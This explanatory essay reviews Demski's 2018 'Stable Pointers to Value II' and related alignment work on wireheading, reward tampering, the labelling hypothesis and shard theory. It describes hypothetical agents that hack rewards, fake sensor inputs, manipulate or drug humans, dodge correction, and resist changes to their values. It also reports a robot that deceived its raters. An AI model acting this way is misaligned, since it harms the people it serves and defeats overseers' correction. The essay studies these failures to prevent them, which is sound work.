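# Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value II: Environmental Goals" (2018): teaching an agent to care about the world and not its signals

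## The problem: a goal about the world, taught through signals

*Stable Pointers to Value II: Environmental Goals* is an essay on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial systems pursue what their designers intend. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted it on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2018. The essay is about the gap between what designers want a machine to do in the world and the signals they use to train it. For example, designers who want a bridge might train a machine with camera images, labels and rewards, but a capable enough machine might find a way to produce all of those without a bridge. Demski considers three ways to teach the goal despite this problem and finds difficulties with each.

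In programming, a pointer is a value that holds the location of other data. A stable pointer to human values would be a way to build a machine whose goal keeps referring to what people want, even as the machine becomes more capable. Demski began the series in August 2017 with "Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function", a write-up of a conversation with Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI colleague who later co-authored Demski's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019). A third post followed the 2018 one, and all three are now in Demski's *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019), a collection labeled "brainstorming". The label is fair, since the 2018 essay describes a problem and doesn't offer a system that anyone could build.

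### A sandwich in the room

The phrase "environmental goals" comes from a MIRI research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The fourth of its eight open problems, "generalizable environmental goals", is how to create systems that robustly pursue a goal about the state of the environment, when the usual objective is a function of sensory data. Reinforcement learning is the standard example of such an objective. A system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is one more input, like a pixel. So the system has a sensory goal, a goal about the inputs it will receive, and the designers hope that pursuing it will achieve the environmental goal they had in mind.

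In their example, someone wants a system that makes sure there is food in a room. The trainers put various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad, or they station a person in the room who presses a reward button whenever food appears. Now suppose the system can make a fake sandwich of the right weight that looks real from where the camera and the person are. Every training example fits both "put food in the room" and "make the scale, the camera and the person react as they do to food", so the data cannot distinguish the two goals, however carefully the trainers labelled it.

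The obvious reply is to buy better sensors, and for a machine of modest abilities this is probably the correct reply. A second camera defeats a cardboard sandwich. Taylor and colleagues doubt that the strategy scales to highly capable systems, and the reason becomes clearer in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory. There the task is to put one apricot on a plate, and the teaching signal is a button that a human observer presses on seeing the apricot. The entry lists four ways for the signal and the fruit to come apart:

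- the system makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer;
- it gains control of the physical button;
- it changes the connection between the button and the input it receives;
- it takes over the reward input directly.

An extra camera helps against the fakes but doesn't prevent tampering with the wiring. A further channel could report interference with the reward channel, but it would also be a physical signal arriving at the machine, so a system with a wide enough range of action could interfere with it too.

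Arbital also sketches a toy model that shows why good behaviour in training reveals little about which goal an agent has learned. Let E₁ be a hidden variable that equals 1 when the apricot is on the plate, and let R be the reward. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range within which R always equals E₁. When they later widen the range, some variables that had always been zero start to change, and some of these produce reward while E₁ is 0, more easily than apricots do. Until then, an agent that learned "get R" would have behaved identically to one that learned "make E₁ equal 1". The entry warns that if an experiment's simulation contains even one input that the agent can never sever from the apricot, the agent may pass the test by learning to pursue that input, and the result will not carry over to a world where it can put a screen in front of any camera.

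How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Taylor and colleagues concede that a system asked to make a sandwich has little reason to build an elaborate deception, because making the sandwich is easier. The incentive to fake success grows as the real task gets harder, which is unfortunate because people would most want a very capable machine for hard tasks.

### Two ways to use a reward box

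The agenda attributes the entire problem of reward hacking to the failure to specify a suitable environmental goal. In reward hacking, a system takes control of the mechanism that dispenses its reward. This is also called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Demski's essay also starts from wireheading, and sorts agents by how they relate to whatever scores them.

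A reward-maximizing agent predicts how much reward it will receive after each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected total. An observation-utility agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible future. It predicts the future each action would lead to, scores that future with its current U, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The difference becomes important when the agent can alter the scoring mechanism.

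Suppose a box computes scores for a bridge-building robot. The robot scores 10 if it builds the bridge. It could instead seize the box and rewire it to output 100, but the box as currently wired gives a score of 0 to a future with a rewired box and no bridge.

| Plan | What the box will pay out | What the present box scores that future |
|---|---|---|
| Build the bridge | 10 | 10 |
| Seize the box | 100 | 0 |

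The reward maximizer chooses by the middle column, so it seizes the box. If a failed attempt brings no reward, it will still try whenever the chance of success is above one in ten, because the expected reward is then more than 10. The observation-utility agent chooses by the right-hand column, so it builds the bridge. It would do the same if seizing the box were easier or brought more reward, because its calculation uses neither the chance of success nor the size of the reward.

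In the 2017 post, Demski compares this to philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Boston is a city" uses the name, while "'Boston' has six letters" mentions it. The reward maximizer maximizes "the function in the box", a description that fits whatever function the box contains at the time, so it can do well by replacing the contents. The observation-utility agent maximizes the function itself. It plans with its current function, which gives the empty riverbank a zero even if someone will put a different function in the box tomorrow.

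Demski takes the design from Daniel Dewey, who argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that the goal of maximizing expected reward does not match human goals. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), follows Dewey's own credits to trace the idea back to Nick Hay in 2005. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem, when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

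Dewey's version also covers the case where nobody is sure what U should be. The agent holds several candidate functions, gives each a probability, and averages their scores using those probabilities. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 10, and checking the customer's location subtracts 1. Guessing then scores 5 on average. Checking first scores 9, provided the drone scores each future with the probabilities it would hold after the check. If it kept its probabilities at half and half, checking first would score only 4. So the agent has to let evidence change the probabilities of the candidate functions while the rule for updating them stays fixed. As long as those probabilities are well behaved, the agent cannot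 deliberately raise the probability of whichever candidate is easiest to satisfy.

### What the fix costs

Everitt and colleagues formalized the design as current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, each computed by the reward function in force at that later time. A current-RF agent at time k instead scores all those later states with the time-k function, which changes one subscript in the formula. This requires an agent that simulates the likely results of a policy and can apply a scoring function to them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same condition for what it calls an "elegant solution".

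In the worked example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Two tiles store the rewards for rocks and diamonds, each +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. An optimal ordinary learner sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. An optimal current-RF agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour leaves the tiles alone, avoids the user, and gathers rocks for the rest of the episode, because that is what its current function rewards.

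This is a real drawback, though the 10-against-100 example doesn't show it because the present box was right in that case. The same act can protect a scoring function from both tampering and correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem. The agent plans as if it would control all its later actions under its present function, ignoring that an update would change them. It doesn't dodge the user or touch the tiles, so the correction goes through and it gathers diamonds. The proofs rest on assumptions that may fail outside a grid, including that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties can inspect the function, an agent might gain by rewriting it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

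### The easy problem and the hard one

Demski calls tampering with the reward mechanism the easy problem of wireheading, because a known design change removes the incentive to tamper, so the designers don't have to punish each form of tampering separately. The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the function the machine should optimize, because the designers want it to satisfy a human being, and success therefore depends on what is in that person's mind.

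Suppose the robot's U measures how pleased the client is with the result. Building a sound bridge scores 10. A campaign of flattery and doctored reports scores 100, because it leaves the client delighted with an empty riverbank. The campaign scores higher under the present U, even though nobody has altered it. Uncertainty over candidate functions doesn't automatically prevent this either, if the evidence that moves the weights consists of things humans say and the agent can influence what they say. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick check for any such design, which is to imagine giving the agent a button that rewrites human brains and ask whether pressing it would have positive expected utility.

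The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which are an attempt to solve this harder problem. Such an agent estimates how highly a human would rate each action it could take now, if that person thought it over, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not plan ahead to collect approval later. The client who would be delighted at the end of the flattery campaign has not yet gone through it, and would rate a proposal to start one at 0 today. Byrnes compares this with the earlier fix, in which the observation-utility agent uses its current utility function to judge any plan to edit that function. The approval-directed agent likewise judges a plan to brainwash the human by how that person would rate it before being brainwashed. The main difficulties with this approach are trusting the agent's learned model of human judgment and competing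 with systems that do plan ahead.

The 2017 post's subtitle refers to a stranger way the easy problem can turn into the hard one. Suppose U is what an idealized human society would decide after long deliberation. No machine could compute that outright, so the agent has to estimate its own utility function. If the imagined society would contain a copy of the agent, the agent's choices are correlated with the copy's, and so with the society's decision. The agent then regains some influence over its own goal, even with no physical box to seize. Demski suggested that the agent should count only the effects of its actions on the real world and ignore any effect on its estimate of U.

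Solving the easy problem does not by itself make an agent pursue a goal about the world. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that the function receives about the world, and current-RF optimization addresses only the first. Suppose an observation-utility agent is supposed to get a sandwich, but its utility function U scores camera images. The agent can leave U unchanged, hold a printed photograph of a sandwich up to the camera, and get the highest score from its current U. It will do so if the photograph takes less effort than the sandwich. To prevent this, U has to score states of the world, and somebody has to teach it to the agent with examples that arrive through the same camera.

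## Demski's argument in 2018: three ways to teach the goal, and where each fails

Demski's example is a system that has to learn what building a bridge means from human-labelled recordings of people building bridges and people doing other things. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares three ways to turn these recordings into a goal, and pairs them with the reward maximizer, the observation-utility agent and the approval-directed agent. Demski calls the pairing "a fairly messy analogy", and it mainly shows why each method seemed worth trying after the one before.

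### Learning from the camera image

The simplest method is ordinary supervised learning. The designers train a large neural network to tell successful bridge-building from everything else, and the agent then acts to make the network's output positive. Since the network's input is the camera feed, the agent can get a positive output by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. As with the photographed sandwich, an observation-utility agent does no better here than a reward maximizer.

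The trainers can add negative examples. In one, someone puts a television in front of the camera, everything the camera sees afterwards looks like a successful bridge, and the label is "no". This may teach the network to recognize televisions, but a projector or a carefully lit scale model would need its own examples, and Demski objects that nobody can list all the tricks in advance. The problem gets worse if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays fixed. Demski compares adding negative examples to punishing a reward maximizer separately for each form of tampering.

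A system shown a few dozen tricks might learn to avoid tricks in general. Arbital outlines an experiment to test this with an agent rewarded for putting an apricot on a plate. The trainers widen the agent's range of action step by step, and each step opens an easier way to get the reward without an apricot. In the first phase, an extra signal flags every fake. The trainers then switch that signal off, keep widening the range, and see whether the agent uses its new abilities to produce apricots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the MIRI agenda, comments there that the experiment is worth trying and that nobody had yet done it. But he suspects the agent might learn to avoid only its own interference with the signal, so the training might not carry over to cases where somebody else meddles with the reward button.

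### Learning from the world model

Demski's second method, model-utility learning, has two parts. One learns a world model purely by trying to predict what the system will observe. The other learns the goal from the labelled examples, using a classifier that takes the state of the world model as input instead of the camera image.

The classifier now rejects the plan to use a video. A screen and a real bridge can produce the same pixels, but when the system plans to hold up a screen, its model of the world includes that screen and no bridge. The classifier rejects the plan because the bridge is missing. It should also reject tricks that no trainer thought of, because the riverbank is still empty in the model. Negative examples remain useful, but the trainers no longer need a complete list of them.

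Demski sees a further advantage when the world model changes. Suppose the system first describes the world in terms of solid beams and later in terms of atoms. A classifier trained to detect beams no longer works, because the new model doesn't represent them. Alignment researchers call this problem an ontological crisis. Demski proposes running the original examples through the new model and training a new classifier on the same labels, so nobody has to supply new ones.

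Taylor and colleagues had already sketched a goal of this kind in the 2016 agenda. A person places a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the system stores the state it infers as G, the state to aim for. A function φ condenses each state into a short list of numbers that keeps whatever helps predict future observations. The system prefers states whose numbers are close to those of G. A printed picture of a sandwich scores badly because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

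A virtual-reality device plugged into the system's own inputs is harder to exclude. The device could imitate a sandwich under every later test, so φ might put it right next to G. Taylor and colleagues suggest allowing φ to change only slowly from one moment to the next. Just before the system plugs itself in, it could look around and find no sandwich, which puts that moment far from G. If φ cannot jump, the next moment must be far from G too. They consider this approach plausible but think it needs much more work.

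The sketch is meant to address misleading sensor readings. But G is also a state in which a trainer is demonstrating something to a machine, and nothing in φ specifies that the sandwich is the part that matters.

### The labelling hypothesis

Demski's central objection to model-utility learning starts from the fact that labelling is a physical event. Somebody watched each recording and marked it. A good enough world model represents the labelling along with the river and the steel, so the classifier can use it. One candidate classifier, which we can call the labelling hypothesis, ignores the bridge and answers "yes" when people recorded the situation as a training example for this system and labelled it positive.

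The labelling hypothesis agrees with every training label, because it is defined by those labels. The intended concept, an actual bridge, fits equally well only if the labellers make no mistakes. Adding a negative example, the usual remedy, doesn't help. The trainers would need to label a case negative that is positive under this hypothesis. But a case is positive under the hypothesis only if they labelled it positive, so they would have to give the same case both labels.

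Demski distinguishes the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever the trainers recorded and labelled as a bridge from the hypothesis that it is whatever humans *would* label a bridge. The trainers could build a plywood bridge good enough to fool any inspector, film it, and label it negative because they know it is fake. This example rules out the second hypothesis, since an inspector would call the plywood a bridge, but it fits the first, as would any other example the trainers could add.

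To see how strongly labelling mistakes favour the wrong hypothesis, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 labels are wrong. One standard way to compare hypotheses is to add each hypothesis's length in bits to the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. A label takes −log₂ p bits to encode if the hypothesis gave it probability p.

The intended concept with a 1% error rate gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and each mistaken one 0.01. Encoding the 990 correct labels takes about 14.4 bits (0.0145 each) and encoding the 10 mistakes takes 66.4 (6.64 each), for a total of about 81 bits. The labelling hypothesis predicts all 1,000 labels with certainty, including the mistakes, so it needs no bits to encode them. It is therefore favored unless it takes at least 81 bits more to state than the intended concept does. To overcome this gap, the intended concept would need prior odds of about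 2 × 10²⁴ to one.

More careful labelling reduces the labelling hypothesis's advantage. With one mistake in 1,000 labels, the advantage is about 11 bits. With no mistakes, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and the learner chooses between them using its prior, the preference it had before it saw any labels. More labels of the same quality increase the advantage, which reaches about 8,100 bits with 100,000 labels if 1% are mistaken. If the error rate stays the same, enough data will outweigh any fixed prior preference for the intended concept.

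Charlie Steiner reached a similar conclusion after trying to rescue the method. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) wanted a learner with short codes for concepts that are obvious to humans and long codes for alien ones. For example, a Roman could learn to pick out horses from some gesturing and one short word, but would need a long explanation to pick out potassium-40. Steiner still concluded that no prior helps if an undesirable program reliably fits the data better, and that the best-fitting program is "the things the humans would give as examples". This is closer to the version about what humans would do than to Demski's version about what they recorded, but it too fits better than the intended concept because it also accounts for human error.

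### What the agent would do

Demski doesn't describe how an agent with the labelling hypothesis would behave, and a reader asked about this in the comments. Read strictly, the hypothesis covers only situations already in the training set. The agent would see no value in a new bridge, however sound, and would have no reason to build one. If the hypothesis also covers examples that people add later, the agent would do best by getting situations into the training set with a positive label. It might build bridges as long as that was the easiest way to get the label, but it might also pressure the labellers or edit the training set itself.

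In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (2018), Steiner takes up the bridge example and imagines "marketing examples" that are persuasive but not good, and a series of flashing lights that makes the trainer press the button. Steiner also points out that the labelling hypothesis is in a sense the true explanation of the data, because humans did pick the examples, so the designers are hoping that the system is not clever enough to find that explanation. This counts against relying on a better world model alone, because a better model will probably describe the labellers better too, and the labelling hypothesis will then take fewer bits to state.

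The same reader asked whether the problem was just overfitting, as when a system trained to play the piano in a green room learns that the green room is part of playing the piano. The two mistakes are related, but the trainers can correct the green-room one by filming a piano in a red room. Taylor and colleagues describe a method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system itself can request the missing example. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a human. Suppose that under one hypothesis the user cares about the type of tank, and under another, the brightness of the photograph. The two hypotheses classify a bright photograph of the wrong tank differently, so the system asks about it. But asking doesn't rule out the labelling hypothesis, because the human's answer becomes another recorded label, which that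 hypothesis also fits.

In model-utility learning, a classifier over the world model could in principle learn "the sensor shows a bridge" instead of "there is a bridge", since both are physical states of affairs. But the trainers can refute the sensor hypothesis with a few examples of faked readings, and the classifier can then reject fakes they never showed it. I think this is real progress on the problem of the video, but not on the labelling hypothesis.

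### Asking people about invented cases

Demski's third method, human hypothesis evaluation, keeps the separate world model, but humans judge the system's candidate meanings of the goal as well as labelling examples. The system tries to predict those judgments when it chooses between candidates. Demski is not sure how this should work, but offers one version in which people classify made-up examples, some of which can be set in imaginary worlds where no human is around to evaluate bridges.

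Suppose the system describes a planet without people, where machines have built a sturdy bridge across a river. This is a bridge under the intended concept but not under the labelling hypothesis, because nobody in that world recorded or labelled anything. The trainer says "yes", which is the first answer to contradict the labelling hypothesis. In a second invented world, a file could mark an empty riverbank as a bridge, and the trainer would say "no".

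The trainers' answers are labels too, but they are not part of the worlds that the classifier has to judge. In the original examples, the label was an event inside the situation, where the classifier could find it. The planet without people contains no such event. The invented cases do less to rule out the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever the trainers would call one if someone described it to them, since that hypothesis also predicts their answers about these cases.

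None of this works unless people understand the cases they are judging. The system's world model may consist of millions of numbers that don't obviously correspond to rivers and bridges, and Demski calls the task of explaining it to humans "its own pandora's box". Taylor and colleagues call a related difficulty informed oversight. A person may not notice that a machine has plagiarized a novel, even if the machine is less intelligent than the person, because copying is easier than detecting a copy.

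Another reader was frustrated that model-utility learning comes with no guarantee, but wondered whether it was still nearly right and perhaps needed only a better account of reference and more human-like concepts. Demski replied that it was easy to share the intuition that the approach should work, and that there ought to be some way to tell the system what mistake it is making. But fixing such failures seemed to require changing the feedback loop. Demski also suspected that a system should learn what a human would want it to do in a given situation, rather than a utility function. This would again require the system to explain its possible states of mind to a human.

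### Stable pointers in "Embedded Agency"

Later in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant put the problem in a wider context with *Embedded Agency*, a web series that came out as a paper in 2019. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it is made of physical parts that it or others can alter. Traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, so no plan could involve rewiring the agent.

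MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), the instalment that deals with stable pointers, is about an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor. A human building an AI system is in this position, and so is an agent that has to trust what it will become after years of learning. Often the first agent can't write down exactly what it wants. The goals may also make little sense to the successor, as a toddler's goals would to an adult who tried to optimize them.

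Demski and Garrabrant define a stable pointer as an indirect reference to values that can't be optimized directly, one "which doesn't thereby encourage hacking the repository of value". The repository is wherever the agent treats value as being recorded, such as a reward button or a human brain. As in the bridge post, they stress that the structure of the feedback loop matters a great deal, and they draw on the same paper about corrupted reward channels. They add that the original agent must have the right place in that loop, which is hard to arrange because the agent doesn't know enough.

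They also discuss difficulties that the bridge post mentions only in passing or not at all. A system must identify humans before it can learn what they want, and object recognition that is only good on average could lead back to wireheading. Steiner met the same obstacle when trying to treat the trainer's examples as moves in a cooperative game. The system would have to know which part of the world was the other player, and telling it that would again require pointing at something.

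A system that has correctly identified the humans still faces the hard problem of wireheading. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an observation-utility agent might make its job easier by giving people a drug that makes them care about nothing except taking it.

They compare these failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. MIRI distinguishes four ways in which this happens:

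- **Regressional:** the proxy is only an imperfect guide, so the best-looking choices disappoint, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- **Extremal:** strong optimization leads into unusual cases where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
- **Adversarial:** another agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

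Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether wireheading and the manipulation of humans belong under one of these or form a fifth kind. In the 2019 version, they suggest two readings. On the extremal reading, ordinary actions involve no manipulation, but the actions with the highest scores tend to. On the causal reading, the agent's intervention breaks the link between the process that teaches it values and the behaviour its designers want. Neither version's discussion of stable pointers includes the comparison of the three teaching methods or the labelling hypothesis.

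## The view that a goal defined on a world model can be enough

Demski rejects model-utility learning because the labelling hypothesis always fits the examples at least as well as the intended concept does. A defender of the approach can accept this and argue that fit alone doesn't decide what a system learns. Designers also choose which features of the world model the goal can depend on. And training happens in some order, so a system might settle on the concept of a bridge long before its world model includes the labelling process.

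### Choosing the features

Before an agent can learn a utility function over states of the world, according to Taylor and colleagues, its designers have to supply a format for describing states, a prior over possible utility functions, and a rule that connects those functions to what the agent observes. Work by Everitt and Hutter in 2016 helps with the rule, because in some cases an agent can treat its reward as evidence about the utility function instead of as the thing to maximize. The other two items remain open. The agenda's sandwich proposal tries to get by with one good example, the demonstrated state G, and a measure of similarity to it:

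U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Here φ is the function described earlier, which condenses a state into a few numbers that help to predict observations. The bars stand for distance, so the score is zero when φ gives S and G the same numbers, and negative otherwise.

The agenda compares three states: a real sandwich (A), a printed picture with a rock on the scale and a deceived human at the button (B), and a "delusion box", the virtual-reality device plugged into the system's own inputs (C). To see how these states score, suppose φ consists of just two numbers, the chance that the camera input shows a sandwich now and the chance that it would still show one after the system moved the camera.

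| State | Sandwich now | Sandwich after moving the camera | Distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: picture and rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: delusion box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The moment before C | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Prediction separates A from B but not from C, because the box supplies the right images whatever the system does.

The proposed fix, a φ that can change only slowly, relies on the last row. If φ can change by at most 0.5 from one moment to the next, then C is within 0.5 of a point that is 1.41 from G, so C must be at least 0.91 from G. Taylor and colleagues think the idea is worth exploring partly because slowly changing features have already proved useful in reinforcement learning.

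However, limiting each step doesn't limit the total distance. At 0.5 per step, φ can cover the 1.41 in three steps, so a delusion box that faded in gradually might bring the system to G without a jump. A tighter limit would slow this down, but it would also delay the credit for a real sandwich, which has to arrive in the room at some moment too.

In the comments on the 2017 post, a reader asked whether the delusion box belonged to the easy problem of wireheading or the hard one, and Demski divided it in two. A goal defined on the world model solves the easy part, because an agent that knows the box isn't real sees no value in entering it. The hard part is that no world model is perfect, so there may be "generalized delusion boxes", situations that the model represents incorrectly in a way that produces a high score. Choosing a better φ can't fix this, since φ only summarizes what the model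 contains.

The trainer's presence in G is also a problem. A φ that predicts well will probably encode the trainer, because people affect what happens next, so a sandwich in an empty room would score worse than one with the trainer beside it. The designers could add demonstrations that vary everything except the sandwich, but they would then be collecting and marking examples again, which reintroduces the labelling hypothesis.

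### Pointing at a cause

Arbital's toy problem states the same challenge in statistical terms. The agent has to pursue E₁, the hidden variable for the apricot on the plate, even after a wider range of actions lets it get the reward R without an apricot.

One way to address this is to train the agent not to tamper, using the flagged fakes described earlier. For that experiment, the entry also requires the agent to get better at producing apricots as its range of action grows. Otherwise the designers could pass the test by switching off its learning.

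The other way is to identify the cause. The designers would treat the environment as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. While the agent is still passive and cannot disturb the signals, an algorithm would single out E₁ as a hidden cause of what the agent perceives. The agent would then optimize E₁, and keep doing so after it gained the power to interfere. Nobody has such an algorithm. Yudkowsky thinks that training against tampering is much closer to something people could try with existing software, but he finds it an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. He has more hope that an agent that has identified the cause could handle outside meddling. In the most optimistic case, an agent trained not to tamper would learn to identify causes because doing so solved its problem.

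However, R has many causes. An apricot on the plate reflects light, the observer forms a belief, a finger presses the button, and a signal arrives. If each link depends only on the one before it, the data-processing inequality implies that an earlier link can't carry more information about R than a later one. So if the observer is sometimes wrong, "the observer believes there is an apricot" will predict R better than "there is an apricot", and an algorithm that selects the best predictor will choose the belief. Demski's objection therefore applies here too.

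To choose the apricot, the algorithm needs a reason to prefer causes further back in the chain. One possible reason is that the apricot also explains much of what the camera shows, while the observer's belief mostly explains the button. That is a good argument for including apricots in the world model, but it doesn't settle which variable in the model the goal should be about.

### A goal that forms before the agent knows about its training

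A more radical defence, from shard theory, denies that learning a goal is a contest between hypotheses about reward. In a 2023 interview with Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced it as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a liking for sweets that shows up near a sweet shop.

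In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When trainers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, they strengthen whatever computations led it to recognize the rubbish, go towards it and put it away. The robot need not care about reward. Turner expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not value reward primarily or for its own sake.

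Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) develops this idea into a detailed story about training an AI to make diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are simpler. The AI eventually kills everyone, but Turner accepts this for the purpose of the exercise because the only test is whether the AI ends up making lots of diamonds.

The network first learns to predict a large body of data and to imitate people, so it has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded approaches. At this stage the network has no information about its training and can't plan around it, so Turner thinks the easiest change is something like "if there is a diamond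 nearby, approach it".

Later tasks, including chess games and mazes, also end near a diamond. Training keeps reinforcing the existing diamond shard and gives little reinforcement to a rival way of getting the same reward. By the time the agent understands how its training works, it already cares about diamonds. It can foresee that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the change. Turner does expect the agent to develop an interest in reward, but only a weak one.

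Turner's account closely resembles model-utility learning, since both attach a goal to a concept that the system formed by prediction. But Demski's version handles an ontological crisis by retraining the classifier on the original examples whenever the world model changes. Each time, the classifier could learn the labelling hypothesis instead, and the new model may describe the labellers in detail. Turner's agent keeps its early attachment and never retrains on the examples. Turner leaves open whether that attachment survives a major change in how the agent sees the world.

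Turner also answers the worry that such an agent would look for something that sets off its diamond concept without being a diamond. Someone who wants to spend time with friends isn't drawn to a plan to fool themselves into believing that they are doing so, because they can see in advance that it ends in daydreaming with no friends around. An observation-utility agent refuses to rewire its scoring box for the same reason.

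A commenter on the 2017 post made the shard theorists' case, saying that both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. Demski agreed that reward learners don't by definition try to seize their reward, and that Dewey's paper was wrong to explain wireheading that way. But in Demski's view, the real problem is that no reward or label can count against wireheading, because an accurate model of whatever produces the rewards will predict them at least as well as any rival model of similar quality. The commenter replied that when trainers give rewards matters more than what they reward, and that agents don't choose their motives by comparing theories of where reward comes from.

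Demski doubted, with low confidence, that the order makes much difference. Demski was picturing large networks as learning by adding up many small changes to their weights. If the change from each example hardly depends on the current weights, the total is about the same in any order. In this picture, all the candidate goals are present from the start, and a late example can promote one of them about as easily as an early one. Demski thought this might be truer of language models than of systems trained by reinforcement learning.

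The commenter objected that this proves too much. If an AI that cares about diamonds finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, no later example can affect it, so the order of the examples matters a great deal. Demski agreed that locking in certain things early might turn out to be important, but found it hard to imagine powerful tools for doing so.

Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, in which neural networks with different architectures learned the examples in standard benchmarks in a similar order. Stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones had learned, then learned others. This makes it more plausible that designers could predict which concepts come first, though the experimenters also made synthetic datasets on which the shared order disappeared. The experiments don't address the point in dispute, which is whether a goal built on an early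 concept will survive once the network finds a better-fitting one.

A commenter on the diamond post noted that larger networks take smaller steps, which should weaken the effects of order, but that developers usually train them on more data, which may restore those effects. The same commenter found it "too good to be true" that real training should depart from ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Someone replied that humans may have the same convenient properties. That is a fair point about people, but people differ from neural networks in many ways, and the first open question on Turner's list is whether shard theory is broadly right.

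### How much a few wrong labels matter

Turner expects training to tolerate occasional mistakes. If a trainer accidentally rewards the agent when it isn't approaching a diamond, this slightly strengthens some unrelated habit, such as turning around near walls. The agent will end up with several shards anyway, and the diamond shard only has to be the most powerful.

One critic called this the fatal flaw in the plan. Wherever the labels are wrong, a shard that follows the labelling process gets the reward and the diamond shard doesn't, so training should strengthen the first shard more. Pope replied that it is very hard to work out the distant source of one's rewards. People learn about their brain's reward circuitry by reading neuroscience, not from being rewarded, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote their lives to stimulating it. A network may memorize the occasional labelling mistakes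 instead of finding the process behind them.

In a stronger version of the argument, the critic said that the agent doesn't need to understand the whole labelling process, because human errors have simple patterns that it can pick up early. In one well-known experiment with human feedback, a robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball, which made it look to the raters as though it had grasped the ball. It could learn this without knowing that the raters existed.

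This problem becomes more serious as the number of labels grows. The earlier calculation gave the labelling hypothesis an advantage of 81 bits after 1,000 labels with 1% of them wrong. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 judgments when the diamond shard forms. With 100 judgments, one of them wrong, the advantage is only about 8 bits, or odds of roughly 270 to one. A learner's initial preference for a concept it already has could plausibly outweigh that, but not the thousands of bits that build up if the same kind of feedback continues through a long training run.

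The disagreement is about whether those later bits count. If training keeps comparing all the candidate goals by how well they fit the feedback, it will eventually favor the labelling hypothesis or a simpler variant of it. If early learning prevents later rivals from getting credit, a short period of careful labelling might be enough. Turner denies that shards gain weight the way hypotheses do in a prediction contest. The critic thinks the old arguments still apply when restated in terms of shards.

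Behaviour alone can't easily settle this. The robot with the gripper might have been pursuing high ratings, working from a faulty concept of grasping, such as "the gripper covers the ball in the picture", or just repeating a movement that had worked before. Moving the camera would help to identify the last case, because the robot would keep making the old movement. Giving the raters a different view from the robot's would help to distinguish the faulty concept from an interest in ratings, but only if the robot knew about the second view. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret as long as the same actions both complete the task and pass the check.

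For this reason Turner would also look inside the network. Researchers could find the internal features that a diamond activates, then adjust the training scenes until only those features distinguish the rewarded cases from the others. Since the diamond shard is supposed to form early, they could study this in systems much weaker than the ones that worry people. Even if they succeeded, they still wouldn't know what happens to the shard later. Another critic of the plan argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds produces an unintelligent robot, and that tasks hard enough to teach it to think will reward many other internal goals. In Turner's own story, the agent also acquires shards for power, games and human approval.

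### Values that exist only in a human's model of the world

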